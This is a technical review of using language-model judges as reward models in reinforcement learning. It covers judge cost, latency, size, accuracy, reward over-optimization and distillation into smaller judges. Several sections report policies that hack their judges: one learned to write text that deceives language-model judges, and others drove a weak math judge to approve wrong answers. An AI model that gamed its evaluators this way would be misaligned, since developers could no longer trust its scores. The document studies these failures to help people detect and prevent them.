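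Whether the extra money is well spent depends on how many hard cases the policy produces. On the full set, Sun and colleagues found that a judge 42 times cheaper was only about 3 points less accurate. They consider the strongest judges too expensive for reinforcement learning, which they expect to need millions of verdicts. A million verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8 would cost $98,000. But many academic runs are much smaller. Judging one with 25,600 recordings would cost about $2,500 at the same rate, which plenty of groups could pay once, though perhaps not for every trial run.

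Longer reasoning helped the weakest judges by a few points and the strongest hardly at all. A majority vote among the top three judges cost several times as much as the best single judge and beat it by only about one point, because good judges tend to fail on the same recordings. Sending fewer screenshots was a better way to economize. Using three instead of five changed average accuracy by less than half a point, while leaving out the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points. Changing the screenshots reversed 5% to 7% of individual verdicts even though the average barely moved, but running the same judge again with some randomness reversed 6% to 9%.

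Repeated votes have helped somewhat more when a judge compares responses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that generative judges are better at comparing two responses than at scoring either one. Their method, ranking-based reward construction, turns comparisons into a reward in two ways. In the first, the judge compares the responses to a prompt with each other, and a response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. In the second, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of responses from a separate reference model, called anchors.

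Comparisons replace the K in the call formula with something that can grow quickly. For a group of G responses, comparing all pairs takes G(G − 1)/2 calls per prompt, and comparing each response with n anchors takes G × n. A group of 8 needs 28 calls for all pairs and 64 for eight anchors. The anchors save calls only if there are fewer than half as many of them as there are responses, so three would help here and four would not. For a group of 64, all pairs would take 2,016 calls and eight anchors 512. Wang, Zhu and colleagues present anchors as the cheaper method, which is true for large groups but not for the group sizes of 8 and 16 in their scaling experiments, where they recommend about 8 or 16 anchors. (Sorting the responses instead of comparing every pair would need fewer calls still, provided the judge's preferences are consistent.)

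One experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a judge of the same size, then tested the trained model on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2. In the baseline, the judge compared each response with one reference, and the reward was the probability of the judge's preferred answer.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 score | Calls per prompt for 8 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the judge prefers the response | 35.8 | 8 |
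| Wins against the other responses | 38.7 | 28 |
| Same, with 8 votes per comparison | 40.0 | 224 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 64 with 8 anchors |
| Same, with 8 votes per comparison | 41.3 | 512 with 8 anchors |

The call counts are calculated for a group of eight, not measured in these runs. Switching from probabilities to wins gained 2.9 to 3.6 points. Using eight votes per pair multiplies the calls by eight but added only another 1.3 to 1.9 points. In the example run, comparing all pairs with eight votes each would take 7.2 million calls, each with two responses to read. A team that wants to try ranking would do better to start with one vote per pair.

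### Judge time and waiting time

The time the judge spends working can be far greater than the time it adds to the run. If a call takes 5 seconds, the 3,840 calls in one step of the example add up to 5 hours and 20 minutes of judging, and all 500 steps to 111 days. But calls can run in parallel. When judging starts only after the policy has finished all its responses, n calls of L seconds each, with c running at once, delay the step by about

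$$D \approx \left\lceil \frac{n}{c} \right\rceil L$$

With 256 calls running at once, the judge needs 15 rounds, or 75 seconds per step, which adds 10.4 hours to the run. If all 3,840 calls could run at once, the judge would add 5 seconds per step, or 42 minutes in total.

Responses finish at different times, so the judge can start on the early ones while the policy is still writing the rest. This overlap achieves nearly the same with much less capacity. If the policy takes five minutes to write a batch, the judge has to do 19,200 seconds of work in 300 seconds, so it needs an average of 64 calls in progress. If it keeps up, the only delay left is the 5 seconds it takes to judge the last response. In practice, responses finish unevenly, so the peak will be higher than 64. A team that uses a closed judge should also check the provider's rate limits, since the example sends 5.76 million input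 tokens per step, or 1.15 million a minute.

When a response consists of many actions, judging can begin before the response is complete. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single 9-billion-parameter model in four roles to judge computer-using agents. Two roles describe each action and its effect in a few lines of text. They need only the screenshots around that action, so they can work while the computer carries out the next action and the policy's GPUs are idle. The other two roles use these notes to choose which screenshots to examine closely, and they give the verdict after the agent has finished.

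Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with this judge on three kinds of computer tasks, once with all judging at the end and once with the overlap. They timed each round of interaction and counted any time not used by the policy or the computer it operated as overhead. Most of this overhead was time spent waiting for the judge.

| Average seconds per round | Judging at the end | Judging during the task |
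|---|---|---|
| Total | 58.5 | 48.8 |
| Overhead | 18.3 | 7.9 |

The overhead fell by 57% and the total by 17%. Browser tasks benefited most, with overhead dropping from 24.1 to 8.1 seconds. The benefit depends on how much of the judging can happen early. A judge that needs a finished essay can't start until that essay is written, though it can work while other essays are being written.

The notes also keep the judge's inputs small. With 52 screenshots, the largest request was about 12,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for an earlier judge that reads many screenshots together. Shorter inputs may also improve accuracy, since adding screenshots from the same recording made verdicts worse even though the decisive screenshot was always included.

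A judge on its own hardware can still slow training noticeably. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several rounds. The reward came from an answer key. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, decided which search rounds in a successful attempt found something new and reasoned soundly about it. CW-GRPO, the training method, then gave those rounds a larger share of the advantage. The judge has 116.8 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion for each token, and it fits on one H100 GPU.

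Ordinary GRPO took 8.8 hours on four GPUs. CW-GRPO took 11.7 hours on five, one of them reserved for the judge. Wang, Xi and colleagues correctly report a 33% increase in time, but that figure leaves out the fifth GPU. Total GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5. The judge's GPU accounts for 11.7 of the additional GPU-hours, and the longer use of the four training GPUs accounts for the other 11.6. If all of the slowdown was waiting for the judge, perfectly overlapping judging with other work would have cut the run to 8.8 hours on five GPUs, or 44 GPU-hours, and removed about 62% of the increase. Some of the slowdown may have had another cause, such as the policy learning to search more.

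The slowdown adds an average of 52 seconds to each 158-second step. The score of an 8-billion-parameter policy rose from 29.88 to 31.38 on a test of 400 hard questions, a small gain for a test of that size. Both runs lasted 200 steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether ordinary GRPO would have gained as much from 66% more computing.

### Dedicated, shared and on-demand judge servers

A dedicated server belongs to a single run. It is always available and nobody else's requests can delay it, but it has nothing to do while the policy's weights are being updated. A shared server handles several runs, so one run can use it while another is updating. On-demand capacity grows and shrinks with the workload, which avoids paying for idle machines but brings a start-up delay, because a large judge has to load its weights before it can answer. (The judge can also take turns with the policy on the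 training GPUs, if both fit in memory.)

In *DistRS*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the workload of a reward server in a real training run at ByteDance. The policy wrote CUDA programs, which run on GPUs, and the server compiled each program and, if it compiled, ran it to check the result. Every step produced 2,048 requests. No requests arrived for about half of each step, then most arrived close together, and a few came later from the longest responses. The work per step increased over the run because the policy learned to write programs that compiled, so the server had to run more of them.

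The DistRS system combines sharing with on-demand capacity. Training cannot continue until the whole batch has its rewards, so only the request that would finish last has to start immediately. The others can wait as long as they finish before it does. DistRS uses the previous batch to simulate the next and find the smallest number of machines that keeps the added delay within a set limit, with some spare capacity for requests that run unusually long. When several runs compete, the batch due to finish first gets priority. The training program signals when the policy starts writing, so new machines can start up before the first request arrives.

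Zhu and colleagues tested DistRS on six simultaneous copies of the recorded workload with staggered starting times. The baseline gave each run its own machines, enough that no request had to wait. It used 3.79 times as much GPU time and 1.98 times as much CPU time to compute rewards as DistRS did. DistRS added an average of 0.62 seconds to steps that lasted more than 600 seconds. When the policy generated responses almost continuously on separate hardware, the baseline used 3.49 times as much GPU time as DistRS.

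These savings apply only to the reward servers, not the whole training run. They would probably be smaller for a team that already lets requests queue, and a team with only one run has no other run to share the servers with. The factor of 3.79 should not go into a budget for a judge model, because each CUDA program needed a GPU to itself for accurate timing, whereas a judge can process many requests together. The scheduling principle also applies to judges, because GRPO needs all the scores in a group no matter what produces them.

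### When the judge is the larger expense

The cost of the judge does not depend on the size of the policy. In the example run, judging costs $6,720 whether the policy has 1 billion parameters or 100 billion. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would buy 2,240 GPU-hours. This is ten times what it would cost to train a small policy on eight GPUs for 28 hours, and 10% of what it would cost to train a large one that needs 22,400 GPU-hours.

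Costs vary just as widely in the measured cases. At the same assumed price, the search agents' ordinary GRPO run would cost about $106, and the judge and the longer training time would add $70. That run produced 25,600 attempts. Judging as many recordings at Claude Opus 4.8's rate from *OSReward* would cost $2,500, more than twenty times the cost of training. Those recordings are more expensive to read because they contain screenshots, but that difference is far too small to explain the whole gap. Judging with programs can also be expensive. Zhu and colleagues report that in some runs that rely heavily on ordinary processors, computing the rewards costs about as much as training.

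The judge is therefore probably a minor cost when it is an efficient open-weight model, writes short verdicts, or scores the outputs of a large policy. It tends to be most of the cost when the policy is small and the judge is a closed model that reasons about every criterion or reads long recordings. In such a run, using a smaller judge or calling the large one less often will save more than any improvement to the training program.

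Waiting time needs a separate check, because a cheap judge can still be slow. Extra judging capacity will hardly shorten the run if the judge already finishes each batch soon after the policy does. But if requests to the judge pile up while the policy is generating responses, faster hardware for the policy will only make the queue longer.

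## How large and how accurate the judge must be

A smaller judge saves money only if the policy still improves under it. Early practice suggests that the judge can be much smaller than the policy. In 2022, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in sizes up to 175 billion parameters. Researchers have since trained policies against judges of many sizes and measured the results with a reference evaluator, a more trusted judge or checker not used in training. In these experiments, larger judges usually produced better policies, but judges with higher static accuracy, meaning that they were right more often on a fixed test set, did not always produce better ones.

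### Reward-model size and over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can train against reward models of different sizes before it gets worse. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using PPO without a KL penalty.

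The small reward model's score kept rising during training, while the reference score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the reference score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves early on, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain as the policy moves away from its starting point. The same α fitted reward models of every size, while β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew.

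A small change in β has a large effect because the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With hypothetical coefficients, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and the policy is back to its original quality when d reaches 7.4. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5. For best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses without training the policy, the curve was d(α − βd), and a larger reward model again helped.

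With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, reward models of all sizes did little better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its reference score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its reward model score and its reference score was almost the same. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size. If that held generally, a developer could choose a judge by validation loss alone.

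They warned that these curves might no longer hold once policies became capable enough to manipulate the reward model. Their policies were GPT-3 models, and the reference was a slightly larger model of the same kind as the judges.

### Judges larger than the policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, repeated the exercise with generative judges and creative writing. They trained a reference evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The reference agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 further pairs. They used its verdicts to train judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two versions. They trained one version to give only a verdict, by imitating the reference's verdicts. They trained the other to reason before giving its verdict, using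 GRPO with a reward for matching the reference's verdict.

The judges then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online direct preference optimization. At each step the policy writes two stories per prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other. After every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of stories, and the reference compared stories from different stages and runs. They turned the results into Elo ratings, in which a lead of Δ points means an expected win rate of

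$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points, for instance, corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a higher rating when trained with a verdict-only judge larger than itself. Averaged over the five best stages of each run, its rating was 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with an 8-billion one and 1630 with a 14-billion one. The policy trained with the largest judge would be expected to beat the one trained with the smallest about 72% of the time. With reasoning judges, the rating did not rise as steadily, and was 1488 with the 8-billion judge and 1437 with the 14-billion one.

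Enlarging the policy had a similar effect. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion verdict-only judge reached 1645, about as high as the 4-billion policy with the 14-billion judge. However, a larger policy needs more compute every time someone uses it, whereas a larger judge needs more only during training. Raychev and colleagues summarized the 16 main runs with a fitted formula, in which doubling the size of a verdict-only judge adds 136 points and doubling the size of the policy trained with it adds 176. Sixteen runs are too few to reliably predict the result of a new doubling.

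### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge was rated higher. The table gives that policy's lead, again using the five best stages of each run.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the verdict-only judge's policy (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
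| 0.6B | 4B | −19 | −59 to 25 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 94 | 48 to 134 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 24 | −2 to 65 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 159 | 133 to 214 |
| 4B | 4B | 141 | 93 to 189 |
| 4B | 8B | 25 | −18 to 88 |
| 4B | 14B | 193 | 134 to 257 |
| 8B | 4B | 243 | 189 to 343 |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of the run, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference's rating fell from 803 to 501.

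The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge matched the reference's labels 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

These results come from a single run per setting, and the intervals reflect only the sampling of comparisons, not variation between training runs. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment cannot show that reasoning itself was the problem. The reference judge may have favored the verdict-only side because it is also a verdict-only Qwen3 model. When a different judge, Qwen3-235B, compared the best stories from two of the settings, the verdict-only side won just 42 of 80 comparisons. A highly rated policy could also write repetitive stories. In the setting where the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the best verdict-only policy's stories began with the same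 line.

The evidence against using reasoning judges is therefore weak, but there is stronger evidence against choosing a judge by its static accuracy. The same reference labeled the accuracy test and rated the policies, yet ranking the judges by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by the ratings of the policies they were used to train.

### Reasoning judges and a reference that failed

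An earlier study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite about reasoning. It used gpt-oss-120b as the reference, trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its scores for general instructions, and then trained policies against those judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Every policy trained with a judge that gave a verdict without reasoning ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the decline in the reference score and let it peak higher, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, but none prevented the decline. With some reasoning judges, the reference score rose until the end of training.

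Static agreement with the reference did not distinguish the judges that failed from those that seemed to succeed. The measure below is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Policy's reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict only | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, verdict only, with the reference's rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
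| 8B, reasoning, learned from scores alone | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning, learned from the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Rises |

A 4-billion-parameter judge apparently outdid a 14-billion-parameter judge that agreed with the reference more often. But when Liu, Yu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the high-scoring policy they examined had learned to write text that deceives language-model judges. It did so in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, and revising the reference's instructions several times did not stop it. The deception also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues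 had expected this kind of manipulation from more capable models.

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about which kind of judge is better, but in both, the better judges resembled the reference. Raychev and colleagues' reference gives only a verdict, and their verdict-only judges did better. In the other study, the reference was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before giving a verdict, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did better. A policy that learns to score well with a judge will probably also score well with a reference that works the same way, whether or not its responses improve. Neither study tested this explanation directly, although Raychev and colleagues consider a version of it for their own results.

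### Judge skill or the gap between judge and policy

Mathematics problems with an answer key avoid the doubt about the reference. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but hid the key from the judge. The judge was given a problem and a solution and classified the final answer as correct or incorrect. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO and used the key to measure their accuracy on 200 other problems.

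Before training, Wang measured how well each judge ranked the policy's solutions. The measure, AUC, is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The next table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which had an accuracy of 0.33 before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | Share of answers accepted, start to step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
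|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.09 |
| None (reward from the answer key) | | | 0.32 |

By the end of training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the judge approved nearly everything the policy wrote, although the policy got 91% of the problems wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge prevented this collapse but did not improve the policy. The judge may not be the reason, since the policy did not clearly improve when the reward came from the answer key either. On a larger test of 500 problems, training with the answer key raised accuracy by 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero.

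The results for the best judge are clearer with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Training with the true reward raised the policy's accuracy by 5.4 points on the larger test (interval 1.3 to 9.6). With the 7-billion Qwen judge, accuracy was 0.61 both at the start and at step 150, so training with the judge did no damage but missed the gain from the true reward. In one case, the judge accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

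Researchers disagree about what makes a judge easy to exploit. On one view, which Wang attributes to Kenton and colleagues (2026), hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, so the gap in ability matters. If so, each more capable policy needs a more capable judge. The other view is that the judge's own weaknesses matter, whichever policy it faces. To separate the two, Wang defined the gap as logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and measured how far the policy had exploited the judge with

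$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is that share before training. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the small policy's wrong answers before training and about 86% later, so h is about 0.81.

Two pairings were chosen in advance to distinguish between the accounts. The 3-billion judge had a gap of 2.40 over the small policy, while the 7-billion judge had a gap of 1.49 over the larger one. If a larger gap protected the judge, h should have taken at least as long to reach 0.3 in the first pairing as in the second, but it took about 17 steps in the first and 45 in the second. The other pair of runs also contradicted the gap account. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, the level at which h settled correlated more strongly with the judge's AUC (−0.69) than with the gap (−0.30),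 though with only 12 combinations the difference could be chance.

The evidence leans toward the judge's own skill mattering more than the gap between judge and policy, but nearly all of it comes from judges at least as strong as the policy. In the one exception, a 0.6-billion-parameter judge scored a policy that solved about as many problems as it did. The policy's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.465, with no sign of an extra penalty for the smaller judge. A judge much weaker than its policy, the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues, remains untested here. Some of Raychev and colleagues' results do suggest that the gap matters. Under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion policy at around step 320. Wang is the sole author of his paper, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote it under his direction, so independent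 replication would be more valuable than usual.

Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of a judge's skill. Among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges, h settled at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Within each family, however, the larger judge performed better.

### When static accuracy is a useful guide

In a study of phone-operating agents, more accurate judges produced better policies. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*) had people label 931 recordings of agents as successes or failures. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on easy tasks from AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks with built-in checking programs, and changed only the source of the reward. Each result below is the best success rate during training, averaged over three runs.

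| Source of the reward | Accuracy on AndroidWorld recordings | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in checker | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% |

The two least accurate judges, GPT-5.2 and Qwen, made different mistakes. GPT-5.2's success verdicts were correct 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen's. The better result with GPT-5.2 suggests that accepting failed attempts does more harm than rejecting successful ones, but the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training. Wang, Gu and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. The checker's large lead may be partly an artifact, because a checker also measured the final success rates.

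The studies may differ because some tested their judges on material closer to what the judges would score in training. Wang measured AUC on the policy's own solutions, and the phone judges were tested on the kind of task that the agent later practiced. Raychev and colleagues tested their judges on stories written by people, and Liu, Yu and colleagues used responses from a pool of other models. The judges in the first two studies were also similar to each other, since all were general models given a prompt, while the reversals occurred between judges trained in different ways. A static test is probably most useful for comparing similar judges on responses from the policy about to be trained.

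### Tied scores

Even when a judge is tested on the right responses, its accuracy can mislead, because GRPO learns from differences between the scores in a group. Suppose a policy writes eight responses, two good and six bad. A judge that rejects them all is right 75% of the time, but the policy learns nothing from eight equal scores. A judge that accepts both good responses and three of the bad ones is right only 62.5% of the time, but it gives each good response an advantage of +0.77 and the bad ones an average of −0.26, which pushes the policy in the right direction.

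*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this kind of loss occurs. Its tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that receive identical rewards. If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 53.6%. The paper also counts the groups in which all eight scores are the same. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, marked responses to medical and scientific questions against rubrics, giving a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. The ranges cover two policies and both subjects.

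| Judge | Criteria per call | Tied pairs | Groups with one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | One | 26% to 38% | 3% to 8% |
| 3B | All | 39% to 64% | 8% to 34% |
| 20B | One | 29% to 35% | 4% to 6% |
| 20B | All | 32% to 36% | 5% to 8% |

Putting all criteria into one call is considerably cheaper, but it can make a small judge worse at telling responses apart. On scientific questions, it led a 3-billion-parameter judge to give every response in a group the same score for a quarter to a third of groups. A larger judge was hardly affected.

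When the judges rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of judging it true or false, the tie rate fell in all eight settings, and the trained policy scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. The gains were small, typically between 0.005 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefit came almost entirely from the 20-billion-parameter judge, with which the policy scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, against three of eight with the smaller judge. Yet using ratings made the larger judge less accurate in all four settings, as measured against labels from three stronger models. The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because a rating, unlike a true-or-false verdict, can be partly right.

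In the same experiments, a larger judge sometimes made little difference. With true-or-false verdicts and one criterion per call, replacing the 3-billion-parameter judge with the 20-billion-parameter one changed the scores of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy by at most 0.008 on four tests. The larger judge raised the scores of a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 0.012 to 0.032. The grader for these tests, gpt-oss-120b, is from the same model family as the larger judge, so the results may slightly overstate that judge's benefit.

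### Choosing a size with pilot runs

No parameter count or accuracy threshold holds across these experiments, so a developer can choose a judge by training briefly with several and comparing the resulting policies.

1. Collect a few hundred responses from the policy as it stands, have people or an answer key mark them, and measure each candidate judge's AUC and tie rate. Drop the judges that can barely rank the responses or that give most groups a single score.
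2. Train the same starting policy with each remaining judge, including the largest one the budget allows. Keep the prompts, group size, number of steps and other settings identical, and repeat each run with at least two random seeds.
3. If some of the prompts have an answer key, add a run that uses the key as its reward. Wang's small policy shows why: without this control, one might have blamed the 7-billion-parameter judge for a lack of progress that the training recipe could explain.
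4. Save the policy at regular intervals and have a reference evaluator score each version on new prompts. The reference should come from another model family and preferably work differently from the judges. People should also read a sample of the highest-scoring responses, since Liu, Yu and colleagues found the deception only by reading.
5. Choose the smallest judge whose policies do about as well under the reference as those trained with the largest judge, allowing for the spread between seeds.

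The test set must be large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters. Wang's study used 200 problems, so each accuracy figure had a standard error of about 3.5 points. To detect a 5-point difference between two policies that each succeed about half the time, a developer needs roughly 770 prompts per policy, or somewhat fewer if both policies answer the same prompts.

In the earlier example of a 500-step run with $6,720 of judging, a 50-step pilot would cost $672 per judge and seed. Fifty steps would have been enough to expose the weakest judges in Wang's experiments, where h reached 0.3 within 20 steps. But Raychev and colleagues' policies peaked anywhere from step 130 to step 460, and in Liu, Yu and colleagues' runs the deceptive responses took hold only after 700 to 1,000 steps. A short pilot can therefore rule out a judge, but it can't show that the judge will stay reliable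 through a full run. The reference evaluator has to keep scoring saved versions of the policy during the main run, so that the developer can stop when the scores start to fall and go back to the best version.

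## Training a small judge to replace the large one

If pilot runs show that only a large judge trains a good policy, the developer can avoid calling it at every training step by distilling it into a smaller one. The large judge (the teacher) marks a sample of responses once, and a small model (the student) learns to reproduce its verdicts. If the teacher is a closed model, the provider's terms may forbid distillation.

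### From labels to a working judge

1. Collect responses like those the policy will write. The best source is the policy itself, sampled on its own training prompts. An untrained policy writes few excellent answers, so the developer should add some from stronger models. Otherwise the student will meet its first good answers in the middle of the run.
2. Have the teacher or people label the responses. Narrow questions work best. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, trained a policy to check claims by breaking them into smaller questions. When they asked a judge how relevant each question was, it scored almost all of them about 0.9. It was more informative to have the judge decide the claim with and without a question's answer and see whether the verdict changed. People should also mark a few hundred of the teacher's cases to show how often it is wrong.
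3. Choose a readout, meaning the way to get a verdict out of the small model.
4. Train on most of the prompts and set the rest aside. All responses to one prompt must stay on the same side of the split, or the student can do well by remembering the question.
5. Calibrate the student's probabilities. Where it puts the chance that a response meets a criterion at 80%, the teacher should have said yes about 80% of the time. A common correction for overconfidence divides the student's raw score z by a constant T, so that p = σ(z/T). With T = 3, a raw score of 6 gives 0.88 instead of 0.998.
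6. Test on new policy outputs. Train the policy briefly against the student, have the teacher mark a sample of what the policy now writes, and check both their agreement and the spread of the student's scores within each group.
7. Refresh the student when the policy has moved. Repeat the check at intervals during the main run, and if agreement falls, add the new labels to the old ones and retrain. The switch should fall between two steps, so that one version scores the whole group.

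A student model that only classifies can be trained on verdicts alone, but one that writes out its judgments also needs text to learn from. The most common training method, according to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), is supervised fine-tuning on labeled pairs or single responses. Some projects show the student each pair in both orders, and more recent ones use reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that ends in the right verdict. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) fine-tunes the model to adopt a judge's style and then applies direct preference optimization to improve its judgment. It reports that this takes only 2% to 40% of the usual amount of data.

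Copying a teacher's reasoning can cause problems if the student would never write that way itself. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) avoids this with rejection sampling. The student writes several judgments, the developer fine-tunes it on those with the correct verdict, and the cycle repeats. A correct verdict can still rest on a bad reason, so *EnGRICH* (2026) splits critiques written by people into individual reasons and matches them one to one with the reasons the judge gives.

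### Three readouts of one model

Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3 models one criterion at a time and read the answer in three ways. For a written verdict, the model generates a 1 or a 0. For the second readout, the prompt ends just before the answer, and a program compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}), \qquad p = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

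If "Yes" has a probability of 30% and "No" 10%, with the rest spread over other words, p is 0.75.

The third readout is a linear probe. It takes the model's hidden state h, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes at the last token of the prompt, and calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets only w and b, a couple of thousand numbers for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and leaves the language model frozen. The program first rescales each number in h by its mean and standard deviation in the training data.

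The test had 300 science questions with two answers each, one from the dataset and one from Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o marked every answer against 6 to 11 criteria. The measure is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for criteria GPT-4o marked as met and one for those it marked as unmet. Each F1 score combines precision, the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that match GPT-4o's, and recall, the share of GPT-4o's verdicts of that kind that the judge also gives. A judge that accepts everything scores poorly because it finds none of the unmet criteria.

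| Judge | Written verdict | "Yes" against "No" | Linear probe | Written verdict after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.642 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model with a probe beat the 8-billion-parameter model with either of the other readouts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the written verdicts erred mainly by being too lenient, with 33.7% of all decisions accepting a criterion that GPT-4o had rejected. One criterion required an answer about the main energy source of stars to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The answer named hydrogen fusion without explaining this, and only the probe rejected it. The probe wrongly accepted only 6.7% of criteria, but it wrongly rejected 9.0%, more than twice as many as the written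 verdicts. For example, it missed a correct wavefunction that the answer stated outright.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from GPT-4o's labels and the first two readouts did not. A developer with the same labels could at least use them to adjust the cutoff for the "Yes" probability, which Xie and colleagues left at 50%. Fine-tuning on the labels raised the written verdict's score from 0.443 to 0.708. Training in the test's format might have raised it further, because the model was trained to judge a whole rubric at once but tested on one criterion at a time.

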